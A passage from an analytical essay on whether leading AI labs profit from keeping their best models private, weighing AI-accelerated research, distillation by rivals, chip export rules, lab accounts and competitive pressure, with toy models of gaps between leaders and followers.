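If C stays at its normal level, L has to be m², which is 9 when m is 3. Cotra allows for an m between 2 and 3, which means a labour speed-up of 4 to 9 times. Because the easiest discoveries are made first, keeping up the new pace takes more and more labour, so the figure may now be about 10. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12.

Earlier figures from the company were lower. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes a March poll of 130 research staff. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI, and Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. In the second quarter, engineers merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, which the company said almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

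In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, which may not reliably judge who led a piece of work. It also doesn't measure how much Claude sped up the work.

Claude does best when a person has already set the goal. In one of Anthropic's regular tests, a model has to make some training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

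Inventing a new method is much harder for AI agents. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked agents to discover a training technique as good as one from a recent paper the models had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of the human technique's gain, despite using thousands of dollars of computing time. This early test was built around a single technique, but it suggests that AI could be speeding up experiments a great deal while people still supply most of the original ideas.

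### Is AI assistance the cause?

Progress in AI capabilities has sped up before, at a time when AI could do little research. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a near-doubling of the pace to April 2024, around the time labs turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning.

In a comment on the METR study, the forum user nostalgebraist (*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page started in 2024) argues that the earlier acceleration came from OpenAI's models. The pace of Anthropic's models did not change in this way until late 2025, when it also roughly doubled. Anthropic may have adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later.

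How much withholding models protects the lead over open-weight models depends heavily on what is causing the speed-up. If the cause is private AI assistants, withholding them keeps followers from getting the same gain. But followers such as Moonshot already use reinforcement learning, so if that is the cause, withholding models would do little to hold them back. METR has seen evidence that outsiders have not, so its view that AI is now the main cause deserves some weight, though outsiders cannot check how well that evidence rules out reinforcement learning.

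OpenAI has published a different kind of measurement, its pretraining loss. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts, so lower is better. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), released the company's internal figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, acknowledging that they would give competitors a clearer picture of where it stood.

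*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) compares 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's code. It fits one line to the period before February 2026 and another to the period after. The loss fell by about 0.022 per year before the break and 0.156 per year after it, roughly seven times as fast.

*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) offers a simpler explanation for the steep fall than a sevenfold speedup in OpenAI's research. OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up pretraining, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, the fall reflects a backlog clearing, and much of it came from ordinary human research.

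Loss also leaves out much of what makes a model capable. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

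Broad capability indexes don't show the break that appears in OpenAI's loss. On 5 December METR hypothesized that this is because models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

Google's evidence is mixed. In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. But on 29 November, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the Financial Times that recursive self-improvement, meaning AI helping to build its successors, had been a major factor in the quality and pace of recent Gemini 4 releases. Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping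 Build Itself*, adds that Kavukcuoglu did not go as far as claiming the process ran by itself.

Both statements could be true. AI might do a large share of the work while progress stays on trend, if each improvement is getting harder to find. Google may also have sped up since October. The earlier statement came with measurements, so it is stronger evidence about the period it covers, but it could be out of date.

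### Diminishing returns

The four-case model keeps the leader's speed at 3 all year. In practice, each improvement could make the next one easier, because better models do better research, or harder, because the best ideas have already been used. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, gave a simple example of this in a 2023 talk at Anthropic.

Suppose one AI worker writes three research papers in three months, and those papers double the number of AI workers that the same chips can run. If the next doubling takes four papers, the two workers finish it in two months, and progress speeds up. If it takes eight papers, they need four months, and progress slows down. Davidson's threshold is a doubling that takes exactly twice as much work as the one before. Data on image-recognition algorithms put the actual increase slightly below that, too close to the threshold to settle whether progress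 would speed up.

Davidson's example has only one lab, but suppose we add a follower that repeats the leader's path three months later. When the leader finishes its first doubling, it is one doubling ahead. If the work per doubling keeps growing at the same rate as in the first two, then by the time the leader finishes its third, its lead has grown to about 1.8 doublings in the fast version and shrunk to about 0.6 in the slow version. Whether the lead grows while the lag stays at three months therefore depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find.

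In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) says the METR study led him to think that accelerating progress was more likely than he had believed. He breaks the process into a loop in which better models supply more research labour, the labour increases total research effort, and the effort produces better models. He now thinks the first link is much stronger than he had thought, and the other two slightly stronger. He considers the evidence far from overwhelming and says it "could still go either way."

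If the leader's speed-up is temporary, the gap ends up smaller than if it had lasted, but the lag may not. If the leader in case D triples its speed for only four months and then returns to normal, while the follower loses 10% of its speed, the gap after a year is 15.2 instead of 31.2. The lag is still 10.4 months, because the follower has just reached a level that the leader passed during its fast period.

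### Scarce chips for experiments

In the 2023 talk, Davidson thought the strongest objection to very fast progress was the need to wait for experiments, but he did not consider it decisive. AI could plan experiments more carefully, catch bugs early and stop a run once the result was clear.

Anthropic's doubling counts against the most extreme form of the objection, which is that extra research labour barely helps unless computing power also grows faster. Davidson finds a milder form more plausible, in which a shortage of computing power eventually caps progress at several times today's pace. One reason is that some algorithms may work only at larger scales, so researchers can't discover them without larger training runs. METR saw no sign of a major bottleneck over the next year, but Anthropic redacted its analysis of several specific bottlenecks.

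Followers have a more serious shortage of chips. In Cotra's formula, a follower with as much research labour as the leader but a tenth of the chips finds new algorithms at √0.1, or 32%, of the leader's speed. If AI does most of the labour, that labour needs chips too, and a follower with a tenth of both moves at 10% of the leader's speed. Borrowing methods from others would raise these figures, but a follower this short of chips could not repeat the leader's path on the schedule case C assumes, even if it could buy the leader's best model.

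So the four-case model probably overstates what a lab gains by withholding its automated researcher from a follower with few chips, since that follower could not have made full use of it. Epoch AI expects leading labs to be able to run more copies of the best AIs on their own research. It thinks this could widen the capability gap even if the gap in computing power stays the same. The leader would not have to withhold anything for this to happen.

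### Followers that automate their own research

A withheld automated researcher speeds up only the leader until the follower builds its own. Suppose that any lab triples its speed once it reaches level 6, and that the leader starts the year at that level. The table compares this case with case D, in which the follower never gets an automated researcher.

| Follower's loss from withholding | Gap and lag without its own researcher | Gap and lag if it automates at level 6 |
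| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 30 units, 10 months | 18 units, 6 months |
| 10% | 31.2 units, 10.4 months | 21.6 units, 7.2 months |
| 40% | 34.8 units, 11.6 months | 32.4 units, 10.8 months |

A follower that isn't slowed by the lack of distillation now does as well as in case C, where it could buy the leader's models. It reaches level 6 after six months and then triples its speed. If the lack of distillation does slow it, it reaches level 6 later, so lost distillation now causes all of the extra gap. The leader's exclusive use of the automated researcher matters more than distillation only if the follower can't soon get an equivalent.

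By that measure, a lab may not keep any one level of ability to itself for long. An open-weight model probably reached the general level of Mythos Preview by early November 2026, a little over eight months after Anthropic's staff got it. Moonshot's researchers may therefore have an assistant about as good as the one Anthropic's staff were using in March. But they have fewer chips to run it on, and Anthropic's staff have since moved on to better models.

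### Theft, or a leader that slows down

A thief who copied a withheld model's weights would get all its abilities at once, without distillation. Suppose that in case D the follower steals the leader's best model after six months. The gap falls to zero. If a shortage of chips then limits the follower to half the leader's speed, the gap is only 9 units at the end of the year, and the lag is three months.

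A larger private lead also makes theft more attractive, because a single copy is worth more. In *AI 2027*, China steals a withheld model and is soon only two months behind. But a government or company that stole a model might use it in secret, which would leave open-weight models as far behind as before.

The leading lab could also choose to slow down. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because it was increasingly able to build the next generation of AI. He called for labs to slow the pace so that safety work could keep up.

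A leader loses more progress by pausing when its research is fast. If the leader in case D stops for three months, it gives up nine months of ordinary research, while a follower slowed by 10% advances only 2.7. The leader still ends the year 22.2 units ahead, more than in case C, where it sells its models and never pauses. It could therefore pause and keep a large lead over the follower, but rivals with similar models would gain on it much faster. Amodei wants companies in democratic countries to agree on limits, with government help where the law makes coordination difficult. He argues that a coordinated slowdown would not sacrifice commercial advantage or America's lead.

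### Restricting chips instead

Governments can also slow followers by denying them chips. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, a US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Overseas data centres had let Chinese labs use Nvidia chips without importing them. The Business Times reported in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) that Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it lost that access entirely.

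A rough way to model this is to halve the follower's speed. Suppose the leader triples its speed and keeps selling its models, but the follower repeats the leader's path at half the pace. The follower gains 0.5 units a month for six months and 1.5 a month for the next six.

| The leader triples its speed and | Gap | Lag in months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sells its models | 18 | 6 |
| Sells its models, and the follower loses half its speed for lack of chips | 30 | 10 |
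| Withholds its models, and the follower loses 10% | 31.2 | 10.4 |
| Withholds its models, and the follower suffers both losses | 36.6 | 12.6 |

On these numbers, chip restrictions widen the gap almost as much as withholding does, and the lab keeps its revenue. Restrictions that halve the follower's speed also reduce the amount withholding adds to the gap, from 13.2 units to 6.6.

The comparison depends on Moonshot's expectation, which comes from unnamed sources and assumes a complete loss of access. Doubling the time between releases may also not halve a lab's progress, because a release after a year could be a bigger step than one after six months. Chinese labs may also find other chips. Epoch AI mentions smuggling, and thinks China is more likely to catch up in making its own chips as time goes on. It considers the gap between American and Chinese AI unlikely to narrow much in the next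 two or three years, but is less sure about the longer run.

The two measures also slow different followers. The new US rule is aimed at Chinese companies, so it doesn't affect American open-weight developers such as Amazon and Ai2. A lab that withholds its best model denies it to them as well. The two measures may reinforce each other for Moonshot, because losing its chips would give it more reason to distill the leader's models as a way of renting computing power.

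## When does it pay a lab to keep its best model to itself?

A lab that withholds its best model gives up income now for research that may be worth more later. Rivals' releases can change the decision, but it is easier to start with one lab and treat its rivals' behaviour as fixed.

### The break-even condition

A lab can use its chips to serve paying customers or to run its own research. To get the most value from them, it would keep moving chips from customers to research until the last one was worth the same in either use. Each extra chip probably adds less to research than the one before, so the lab would usually stop well before it had moved them all.

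That rule determines how many customers a lab can serve, but not which model it sells them. A lab with few spare chips could still sell its best model at a price only a few customers would pay. A chip shortage therefore explains high prices and usage limits better than it explains withholding the model entirely. A lab that refuses every customer needs another reason, such as the work of preparing a release or the help a release would give followers.

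Put together, withholding pays if a release would cost the lab more in lost research, preparation and help to followers than it would bring in revenue, investment, usage data and customer loyalty:

C + P + H > R + F + U

- C is the value of the research that the lab could do with the chips a release would take up.
- P is the cost of the product and safety work.
- H is the harm from helping followers.
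- R is the extra revenue from selling the best model instead of the next-best one.
- F is the value of investors' greater confidence.
- U is the value of usage data and customer loyalty.

R is much smaller than the lab's total revenue, because a lab that withholds its best model can keep selling older ones. It may be especially small just after training. Axios reports that labs typically subsidise their most powerful models at first, so early sales may bring in little profit.

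U is hard to estimate. Customers find faults that a lab's staff would miss, but Anthropic has promised not to train on the data it retains from Fable 5. Customer loyalty seems weak. Axios reports that businesses hesitate to sign contracts with one lab in case a competitor releases something better. Customers who switch easily can also switch back, so a short delay does less harm. Large companies take longer to adopt a new product, though, and a late release delays the start of that process. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Patel in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* that they have to involve their lawyers, change security permissions and reorganise work before they can use a new AI product.

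### Anthropic's and OpenAI's accounts

Anthropic published its accounts on 26 October 2026 in the prospectus for its planned stock-market listing. The half-year totals come from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026), and the second-quarter totals come from Tully's *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (2026). The first-quarter figures below are the half-year totals minus the second-quarter totals. The third-quarter revenue figure comes from Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), and the third-quarter computing cost comes from *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, by Epoch AI's Josh You.

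| Period | Revenue | Computing cost | Revenue per dollar of computing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First half of 2025 | $1.16 billion | $2.33 billion | $0.50 |
| First quarter of 2026 | $4.7 billion | $3.3 billion | $1.40 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | $2.08 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $16.8 billion | Nearly $10 billion | About $1.70 |

Anthropic reports its computing cost as one figure, without separating research from serving customers. Revenue per dollar spent on serving customers was still at least $2.08 in the second quarter, the figure if every chip served customers. If only half did, it was about $4. These are averages, and the least valuable customers may bring in far less.

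OpenAI was much further from covering its costs. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* cites leaked accounts for 2025, verified by the Financial Times, that show revenue of $13.07 billion and total costs of $34 billion. OpenAI spent $2.60 for each dollar it took in. Epoch AI has estimated that in 2024 it spent about $5 billion on computing for research and $2 billion on computing to serve customers. That split is old, and OpenAI's sales have grown a lot since.

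*The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Anthropic warns investors that distillation could make its products less distinctive and let competitors sell similar ones for less. But some distillers are also paying customers. *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) reports that customers who broke Anthropic's rules supplied 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. That comes to $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. Some outside experts think much of it came from distillation, though the figure covers every kind of violation. The company expects that stricter enforcement could slow its growth, according to *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (EconoTimes, 2026).

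### The cost of a three-month delay

Anthropic's revenue rose by $5.2 billion between the second and third quarters. If it had released nothing new in the third quarter and its revenue had stayed flat, it would have lost that amount, minus whatever it saved on serving customers. This is a rough guess. The loss could have been smaller, because some of the growth came from customers using older models more, or larger, because a lab with nothing new to offer might also lose customers.

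That sum is small compared with the company's value. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post on the prospectus, says some investors were discussing a valuation of $1.5 trillion to $1.7 trillion. Three months of private use would make up for the lost revenue if it raised the company's value by about a third of one percent.

The effect on investors could be far larger. They had earlier talked of $2 trillion, at least $300 billion more than the lower figures, and that difference is more than fifty times the lost revenue in this example. The lower figures followed a quarter in which revenue grew by 45%, after more than doubling in the quarter before. Slower growth may not be the main cause, because investors were also worried about AI spending in general. EconoTimes, citing Reuters, reports that shares in three companies that rent out AI computing power fell by more than 30% in October.

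Mowshowitz attributes the slower growth partly to Anthropic's models. Users disliked several versions of Opus, some customers objected to the data-retention rule for Fable, and OpenAI's Astra was impressive. If he is right, a lab's growth slows quickly when it sells a less attractive product. But investors might react differently to a lab that withheld a model it could show them in private. They might even value the lab more highly if they believed the model would soon build better ones.

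### What research would gain from the chips

If half of Anthropic's chips served customers and the company stopped serving them, it would have twice as many chips for research. In Cotra's formula, progress in algorithms depends equally on research labour and computing power, so algorithms would improve √2, or about 1.4, times as fast. If AI did most of the research labour and that labour doubled too, they would improve twice as fast.

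But by You's estimate, Anthropic's computing budget is growing fourfold a year, so it doubles every six months anyway. If losing its customers stopped that growth, Anthropic would have no more chips for research after six months than if it had kept selling, and fewer from then on. Withholding only the best model would free far fewer chips than withholding every model, because many customers would use an older model instead.

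Freeing up chips is therefore a good reason to give up customers only in a very short race. A lab that expects a longer race needs revenue from customers, or investors willing to replace that revenue.

### Patel's argument that the balance is shifting

Patel expects the case for withholding to grow stronger as AI speeds up the leading lab's research, because the lab will then lose more research progress by preparing a release. In the inequality, this means that C and P rise.

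Patel also gives a political reason for a lab to keep its best model internal. He thinks AI is only a year or two from doing some white-collar jobs from start to finish. If each new model then put another group of people out of work, a lab might fear that a release would provoke the public or the government, while internal research would attract less attention.

The export order of June 2026 fits this pattern, because it followed a launch. Zhou notes that Anthropic warns in its prospectus of similar restrictions that could last longer or cover more models. Secrecy also carries political risks, because a government that learned from a leak that a company had been hiding a far stronger model might react more harshly than it would to a launch.

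R also looks small beside what Patel expects a lab to earn by reaching superintelligence first. Anthropic seems to agree at least that automated research is essential. On Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, the company's core plan is to have AI improve AI, and without this it would lose its business to rivals. That gives Anthropic a strong reason to use its models internally, but not necessarily to stop selling them, because sales help pay for the research.

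As a remedy, Patel proposes barring labs from using any unreleased model to build a successor. His argument about incentives is independent of this remedy but depends on how a lab pays to compete with other labs.

### Money from outside

Anthropic funded most of its growth with money from investors rather than customers. In the first half of 2026, the company generated about $3.45 billion in free cash flow, by Tully's calculation, while Parekh reports that it raised $110.8 billion from investors, or about 32 times as much.

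Anthropic's future bills are even larger. Tully counts $630 billion of contracts for computing power, of which Anthropic can't cancel $441 billion (70%). Mowshowitz and Parekh put the total at about $800 billion. The company had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, and Tully expected the listing to raise another $100 billion. That would leave more than $200 billion of the fixed commitments for customers or later investors to cover. Fried points out that many customers pay by usage, while Anthropic owes minimum payments for years whether or not it uses the chips.

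A lab with such contracts can't easily turn customers away for long, because it would have to persuade investors that a model they couldn't see in use was worth more than the sales it was giving up. It might persuade a few large investors who had signed confidentiality agreements, but a listed company has to persuade the whole market and report its results every quarter.

Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* expects the listing to force Anthropic to choose between pursuing its research plans, perhaps at a loss, and delivering results for its shareholders. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that, as a public benefit corporation, the company must balance shareholders' financial interests against those of the people it affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. This gives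 its directors considerable legal discretion, and they could defend withholding a dangerous model even at a large cost.

Outside shareholders also could not easily replace those directors. An independent trust generally chooses a majority of the board, and a company the founders own will hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. But shareholders can still sell, and a lower share price would make it more expensive to raise money and to keep staff paid partly in shares.

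Google could probably withhold a model for longer than OpenAI or Anthropic and still pay for chips, because its parent company, Alphabet, earns most of its money from advertising and other businesses.

### Selling less than the best model

A lab can withhold its best model and still earn income by training a smaller model on its answers and selling that. The smaller model uses less computing power per request, and trailing labs can distill only the weaker model. In the scenario *AI 2027*, the fictional lab OpenBrain does this with Agent-3-mini.

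The quality of free alternatives limits how long a lab can hold back its best model. In May, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. If a lab delayed all its releases by four more months and its followers kept their pace, customers could download models as good as the ones it sold. Some customers can already do this for ordinary work. Cloutier and colleagues wrote in August that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding and agent tasks that had brought Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion. If the lab's private use of its best model sped up its own progress, this limit would ease, because followers would take longer to reach each level and the lab could sell older models without losing its advantage.

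A lab can also sell results. It might use its private model to find and fix flaws in a bank's software, or to design a drug and license it. Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-discovery company, works roughly this way. In January 2024 it agreed to use its own AI systems to look for new drugs for Eli Lilly and Novartis.

If a lab sells finished work instead of access to its model, customers can't query the model, so a rival learns much less. The rival could still train on any code or text the lab delivered. Selling finished work also takes more staff than selling API access, and the lab may be liable for mistakes. Anthropic had 11,900 business customers paying more than $100,000 a year, according to Tully, and it could hardly run a separate project for each. Selling finished work therefore suits a few valuable problems better than it suits Anthropic's main business.

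The remaining compromise is to charge a few approved customers a high price, much as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. This takes few chips, makes it easier to watch for distillation, and could bring in a lot of money. Fried reports that Anthropic's five largest customers supplied about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or roughly $8 billion, and that 250 customers pay at least $10 million a year. But if some of those are software companies that build Claude into their own products, selling to a few customers would still give many users access to the model.

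All three compromises reduce the income a lab gives up by withholding its best model, which makes withholding more likely even for a lab that could not afford to stop selling AI altogether.

### Safe Superintelligence, a lab with no product

Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded the startup Safe Superintelligence in June 2024. The company said it would sell nothing before its first product, a safe superintelligence. It therefore had no revenue to lose by withholding a model, but investors had to fund all its research. By November 2025 it had raised about $3 billion.

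That money is enough to hire researchers and test ideas, but Anthropic's computing costs in the third quarter of 2026 would have used it up in about four weeks. Sutskever argued in a November 2025 podcast interview that such comparisons were misleading because larger labs spend so much on serving customers and building products. But if Anthropic used only half its computing power for research, that half would still have cost nearly $5 billion in three months. Sutskever also said his company might release something earlier than planned, partly because the world would benefit from seeing powerful AI in use.

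Safe Superintelligence shows that investors will fund a lab with nothing to sell if they trust its founders, but not that they would do so at the scale of Anthropic or OpenAI.

### When could the balance tip?

Patel expects the incentive for the leading lab to stop selling its best model to grow as AI does more to improve itself, but he gives no date or level of capability at which it should stop. AI Frontiers tied the same change to AI approaching human level at technical tasks. Dean's forecast for *AI 2027* puts the shift in 2027, but it is largely guesswork.

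The accounts suggest another way to look at it. Suppose Anthropic lost all its revenue but kept increasing its spending on computing fourfold a year, starting from the current $40 billion a year. After t years it would have spent this many billion dollars:

40 × (4^t − 1) / ln 4

Its $131.7 billion would last about 15 months, and another $100 billion from a listing would extend that to about 19 months. These estimates exclude salaries and every other cost, so the money would run out sooner.

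Even so, Anthropic could come close to paying for a one-year takeoff with no customers, and it could last considerably longer if it sold weaker models. It could not pay for a five-year takeoff. The decision depends largely on how long the lab expects a takeoff to last and how sure it is. A lab that stops selling too early could run out of money before its research succeeds, so a lab has good reason to wait for strong evidence from its own experiments before stopping.

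Anthropic seems able to afford to delay a release by a few months now that its research is going about twice as fast as before, and it has already come through one such delay with Mythos Preview. A much longer delay would probably not be worthwhile yet for a lab that depends on investors, unless it could keep its customers with weaker models. The case for a long delay looks even weaker for OpenAI, which lost $20.9 billion on its operations in 2025.

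## Does competition force closed labs to release?

A lab deciding whether to sell its best model also has to guess what its rivals will do. If a rival sells an equally strong model, some of the lab's customers will switch to it. Followers can also distill the rival's model or use it for research, so the lab no longer slows them much by keeping its own model private. The risk of a rival's release is the main competitive check on withholding, but it is weak when a lab is so far ahead that no rival has a comparable model to sell, or when every lab near the frontier withholds at the same time.

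### Two labs with equal models

An invented example shows when competition forces labs to release. Labs A and B have equally strong new models, and each must decide whether to release its own. The research value of an exclusive model is v. Each cell gives lab A's payoff, then lab B's.

| | B releases | B withholds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A releases | 4, 4 | 8, v − 2 |
| A withholds | v − 2, 8 | v, v |

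If only one lab releases, it earns 8 because it gets all the customers who want the best model. If both release, they share those customers and earn 4 each. If a lab withholds its model while its rival releases, the value of its private model falls by 2, because customers leave and followers learn from the rival.

If B releases, A does better by releasing too as long as v − 2 is less than 4, so v must be below 6. If B withholds, A does better by releasing as long as v is below 8. The same is true for B, which gives three outcomes:

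- When v is below 6, both labs release.
- When v is between 6 and 8, one releases and the other withholds.
- When v is above 8, both withhold.

Competition can leave both labs worse off. If v is 5, each lab earns 4 when both release but would earn 5 if both withheld. They could promise each other to withhold, but either could then earn 8 by breaking the promise.

When v is between 6 and 8, each lab would rather be the one that releases. If neither knows what the other will do, both may release or both may withhold. At v = 7, the only strategy both labs can use without either gaining by switching is to release with a 50% chance. Both would then withhold a quarter of the time without any agreement.

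The outcome also depends on how much a rival's release hurts a lab that withholds. If that lab lost 6 instead of 2, then for any v between 8 and 10 each lab would do best by copying the other. Both might release or both might withhold, depending on what each expected the other to do. With more than two labs, a single release could hurt every lab that withholds.

Competition may force closed labs to release their models while AI gives research only modest help. As AI automates more research, private models become more valuable to the labs. Once they are valuable enough, competition may no longer force releases, even if the labs never make a deal with each other.

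### Launches that followed a rival's

Labs launch models so often that almost any release comes soon after a rival's, so timing alone is weak evidence that the rival hastened it. A change to the release plan, or a statement from someone who made the decision, is much better evidence.

Google's response to ChatGPT is the clearest case of competition pushing a closed lab toward release. Google had announced its conversational model LaMDA 18 months before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, but had not opened it to the public. City AM's *Google boss Pichai admits OpenAI won the first round* cites a New York Times report that Google's management declared a "code red" and that chief executive Sundar Pichai redirected several teams to speed up AI development. The Decoder cites a Bloomberg report that Google wanted to add generative AI within months to all its services with more than a billion users.

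In October 2025, Pichai said in remarks quoted by NDTV that without ChatGPT, Google would probably have launched its chatbot "maybe a few months down the line". He added that the chatbot had still had many issues and wasn't yet good enough for people to accept it as a Google product. Pichai ran the company, so this is good evidence that ChatGPT brought the launch forward. But he was speaking almost three years later and had an interest in suggesting that Google had been close behind. Google also launched the chatbot with a lightweight version of LaMDA, so competition led it to release a chatbot sooner but not to release its best model.

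DeepSeek's R1 seems to have had less effect on release dates. On 17 January 2025, three days before DeepSeek published R1, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the reasoning model o3-mini was finished and would arrive in about two weeks, according to BGR's *Forget DeepSeek AI, When Is ChatGPT O3-Mini Coming Out?*. OpenAI released it on that schedule, on 31 January. On 28 January, Altman praised R1 and wrote "We will pull up some releases", in a post that BGR's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Responds To DeepSeek Hype* reproduces. He may have brought other releases forward, but the post didn't name any.

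R1 may have changed OpenAI's attitude to open-weight models more than its release schedule. Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’* (2025) reported that Altman now thought the company needed a new open-source strategy. OpenAI released two open-weight models that August, though both were weaker than its best closed models.

The evidence on whether competition sped up GPT-5.2's release is mixed. Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, and on 1 December Altman declared a code red at OpenAI. Sources told The Verge that OpenAI had moved GPT-5.2's release up from later in December to the 9th, according to TMTPost's *OpenAI Reportedly Accelerates GPT-5.2 Release Following CEO's 'Code Red' Alert*. The model came out on the 11th. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, told reporters that the code red had helped with the release but was not why the model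 came out that week. She said the company had been building it "for many months" (Fortune, 2025).

Both accounts could be partly right. OpenAI can't have built GPT-5.2 in response to Gemini 3, but it could have changed the launch date of a nearly finished model. Even if The Verge's sources were right, the launch moved by less than three weeks, because OpenAI had planned it for the same month.

Keegan's *OpenAI races to release updated ChatGPT in response to Gemini* relays a Wall Street Journal report that, as part of the code red, Altman told teams to pause work on artificial general intelligence and the video app Sora 2 and concentrate on ChatGPT. If so, OpenAI responded to a rival's launch by moving effort away from long-term research, the work for which a lab would want to keep a model private. Altman later said that Gemini 3 had affected ChatGPT less than he had feared, according to Windows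 Central's *Gemini 3 launch had less of an impact on ChatGPT*. This suggests that a lab may hurry a release to keep customers who would have stayed anyway.

### After Anthropic withheld Mythos

Anthropic was well placed to resist competitive pressure to release Mythos Preview in April 2026, because customers who had Opus 4.7 had little reason to leave. This fits the idea that a lab with a large lead can delay a release. No source suggests that a rival's launch led Anthropic to start selling Fable 5 in June.

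Anthropic had closer competition in hacking from GPT-5.5, which had also made a large jump in April. OpenAI was selling GPT-5.5 by June, but Anthropic kept its strictest limits on hacking for months afterwards. This is some evidence that a lab can withhold a capability even when a rival sells something similar, although OpenAI's customers may not have been able to use all of GPT-5.5's hacking ability.

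In June, OpenAI released its next model, GPT-5.6, first to a small group of partners. The Information reported that Altman told staff the government had asked for this and would be "approving access customer by customer", so OpenAI was not following Anthropic's example by choice. He also described the preview as the best way to a wide release as soon as possible.

Google took longer to catch up. In Interconnects in July, Lambert ranked the leading labs by their best models and put Google DeepMind seventh, with a Gemini 3.5 model. By October, Gemini 4 Argon matched Claude Fable 5.1 on Epoch AI's index.

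No source shows that OpenAI or Google released anything early because of Mythos Preview. A withheld model puts less commercial pressure on rivals than one on general sale, because it takes few of their customers. It may still push them to speed up their research.

### What Kimi K3 changed

Moonshot's announcement of Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 put more pressure on prices than on release dates. Artificial Analysis ranked the model behind only Claude Fable and GPT-5.6 Sol, and it cost less than either. Demand was so high that Moonshot had to pause new subscriptions.

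Customers had started moving to cheaper models before then. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* reported that Chinese open-weight models, not including K3, held the top five places by weekly use on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers access hundreds of AI systems. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, told Axios that cheaper models were good enough for many routine tasks and could cost up to 50 times less.

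Some apparent responses to K3 were probably coincidences. Thinking Machines published its open-weight model Inkling on 15 July, a day before Moonshot announced K3, according to a post by the investor Tunguz (2026). Anthropic released Opus 5 eight days after the announcement, which is too soon to have trained and tested a new model in response, though Anthropic could have moved the launch date.

Alibaba's shift toward open release is harder to attribute to competition. The company had usually offered its largest models only through its cloud business, but on 19 July it previewed the 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen 3.8 and promised to publish the weights. Xi Jinping had committed China to open-source AI in a speech the same week, which could explain the change just as well as K3 does.

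Competition doesn't always override a lab's worries about safety. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and that its largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI accepted these delays a month after K3 appeared and while Anthropic was selling very strong models.

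Open-weight competition could make withholding either more or less attractive. Lambert argues that it cuts closed labs' profit margins, which leaves them less to reinvest and makes it harder to raise money. It also makes it harder for a lab to support itself by selling its second-best models, which is a reason to sell the best one. But one investor told Axios that open models would eventually handle 95% of business queries. If only 5% of the work needs a frontier model, a lab gives up less by keeping that model private. In the two-lab example, suppose cheap alternatives cut the payoff for releasing alone from 8 to 6, and for releasing together from 4 to 3. Both labs would then withhold once v passed 6, instead of 8.

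In the cases with good evidence, competition led a lab to release a product a few months early at most, and the product was already well advanced. None of these cases shows competition forcing a lab to release a model it had meant to keep private indefinitely.

### Competitor clauses in safety frameworks

The leading labs' voluntary safety rules also include clauses about rivals' actions. These clauses differ in what a rival must do to trigger them and in what the lab may do next.

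In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, the company allows itself to lower its safeguards for a dangerous ability if another developer builds or releases a system with that ability and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, and then meet three conditions:

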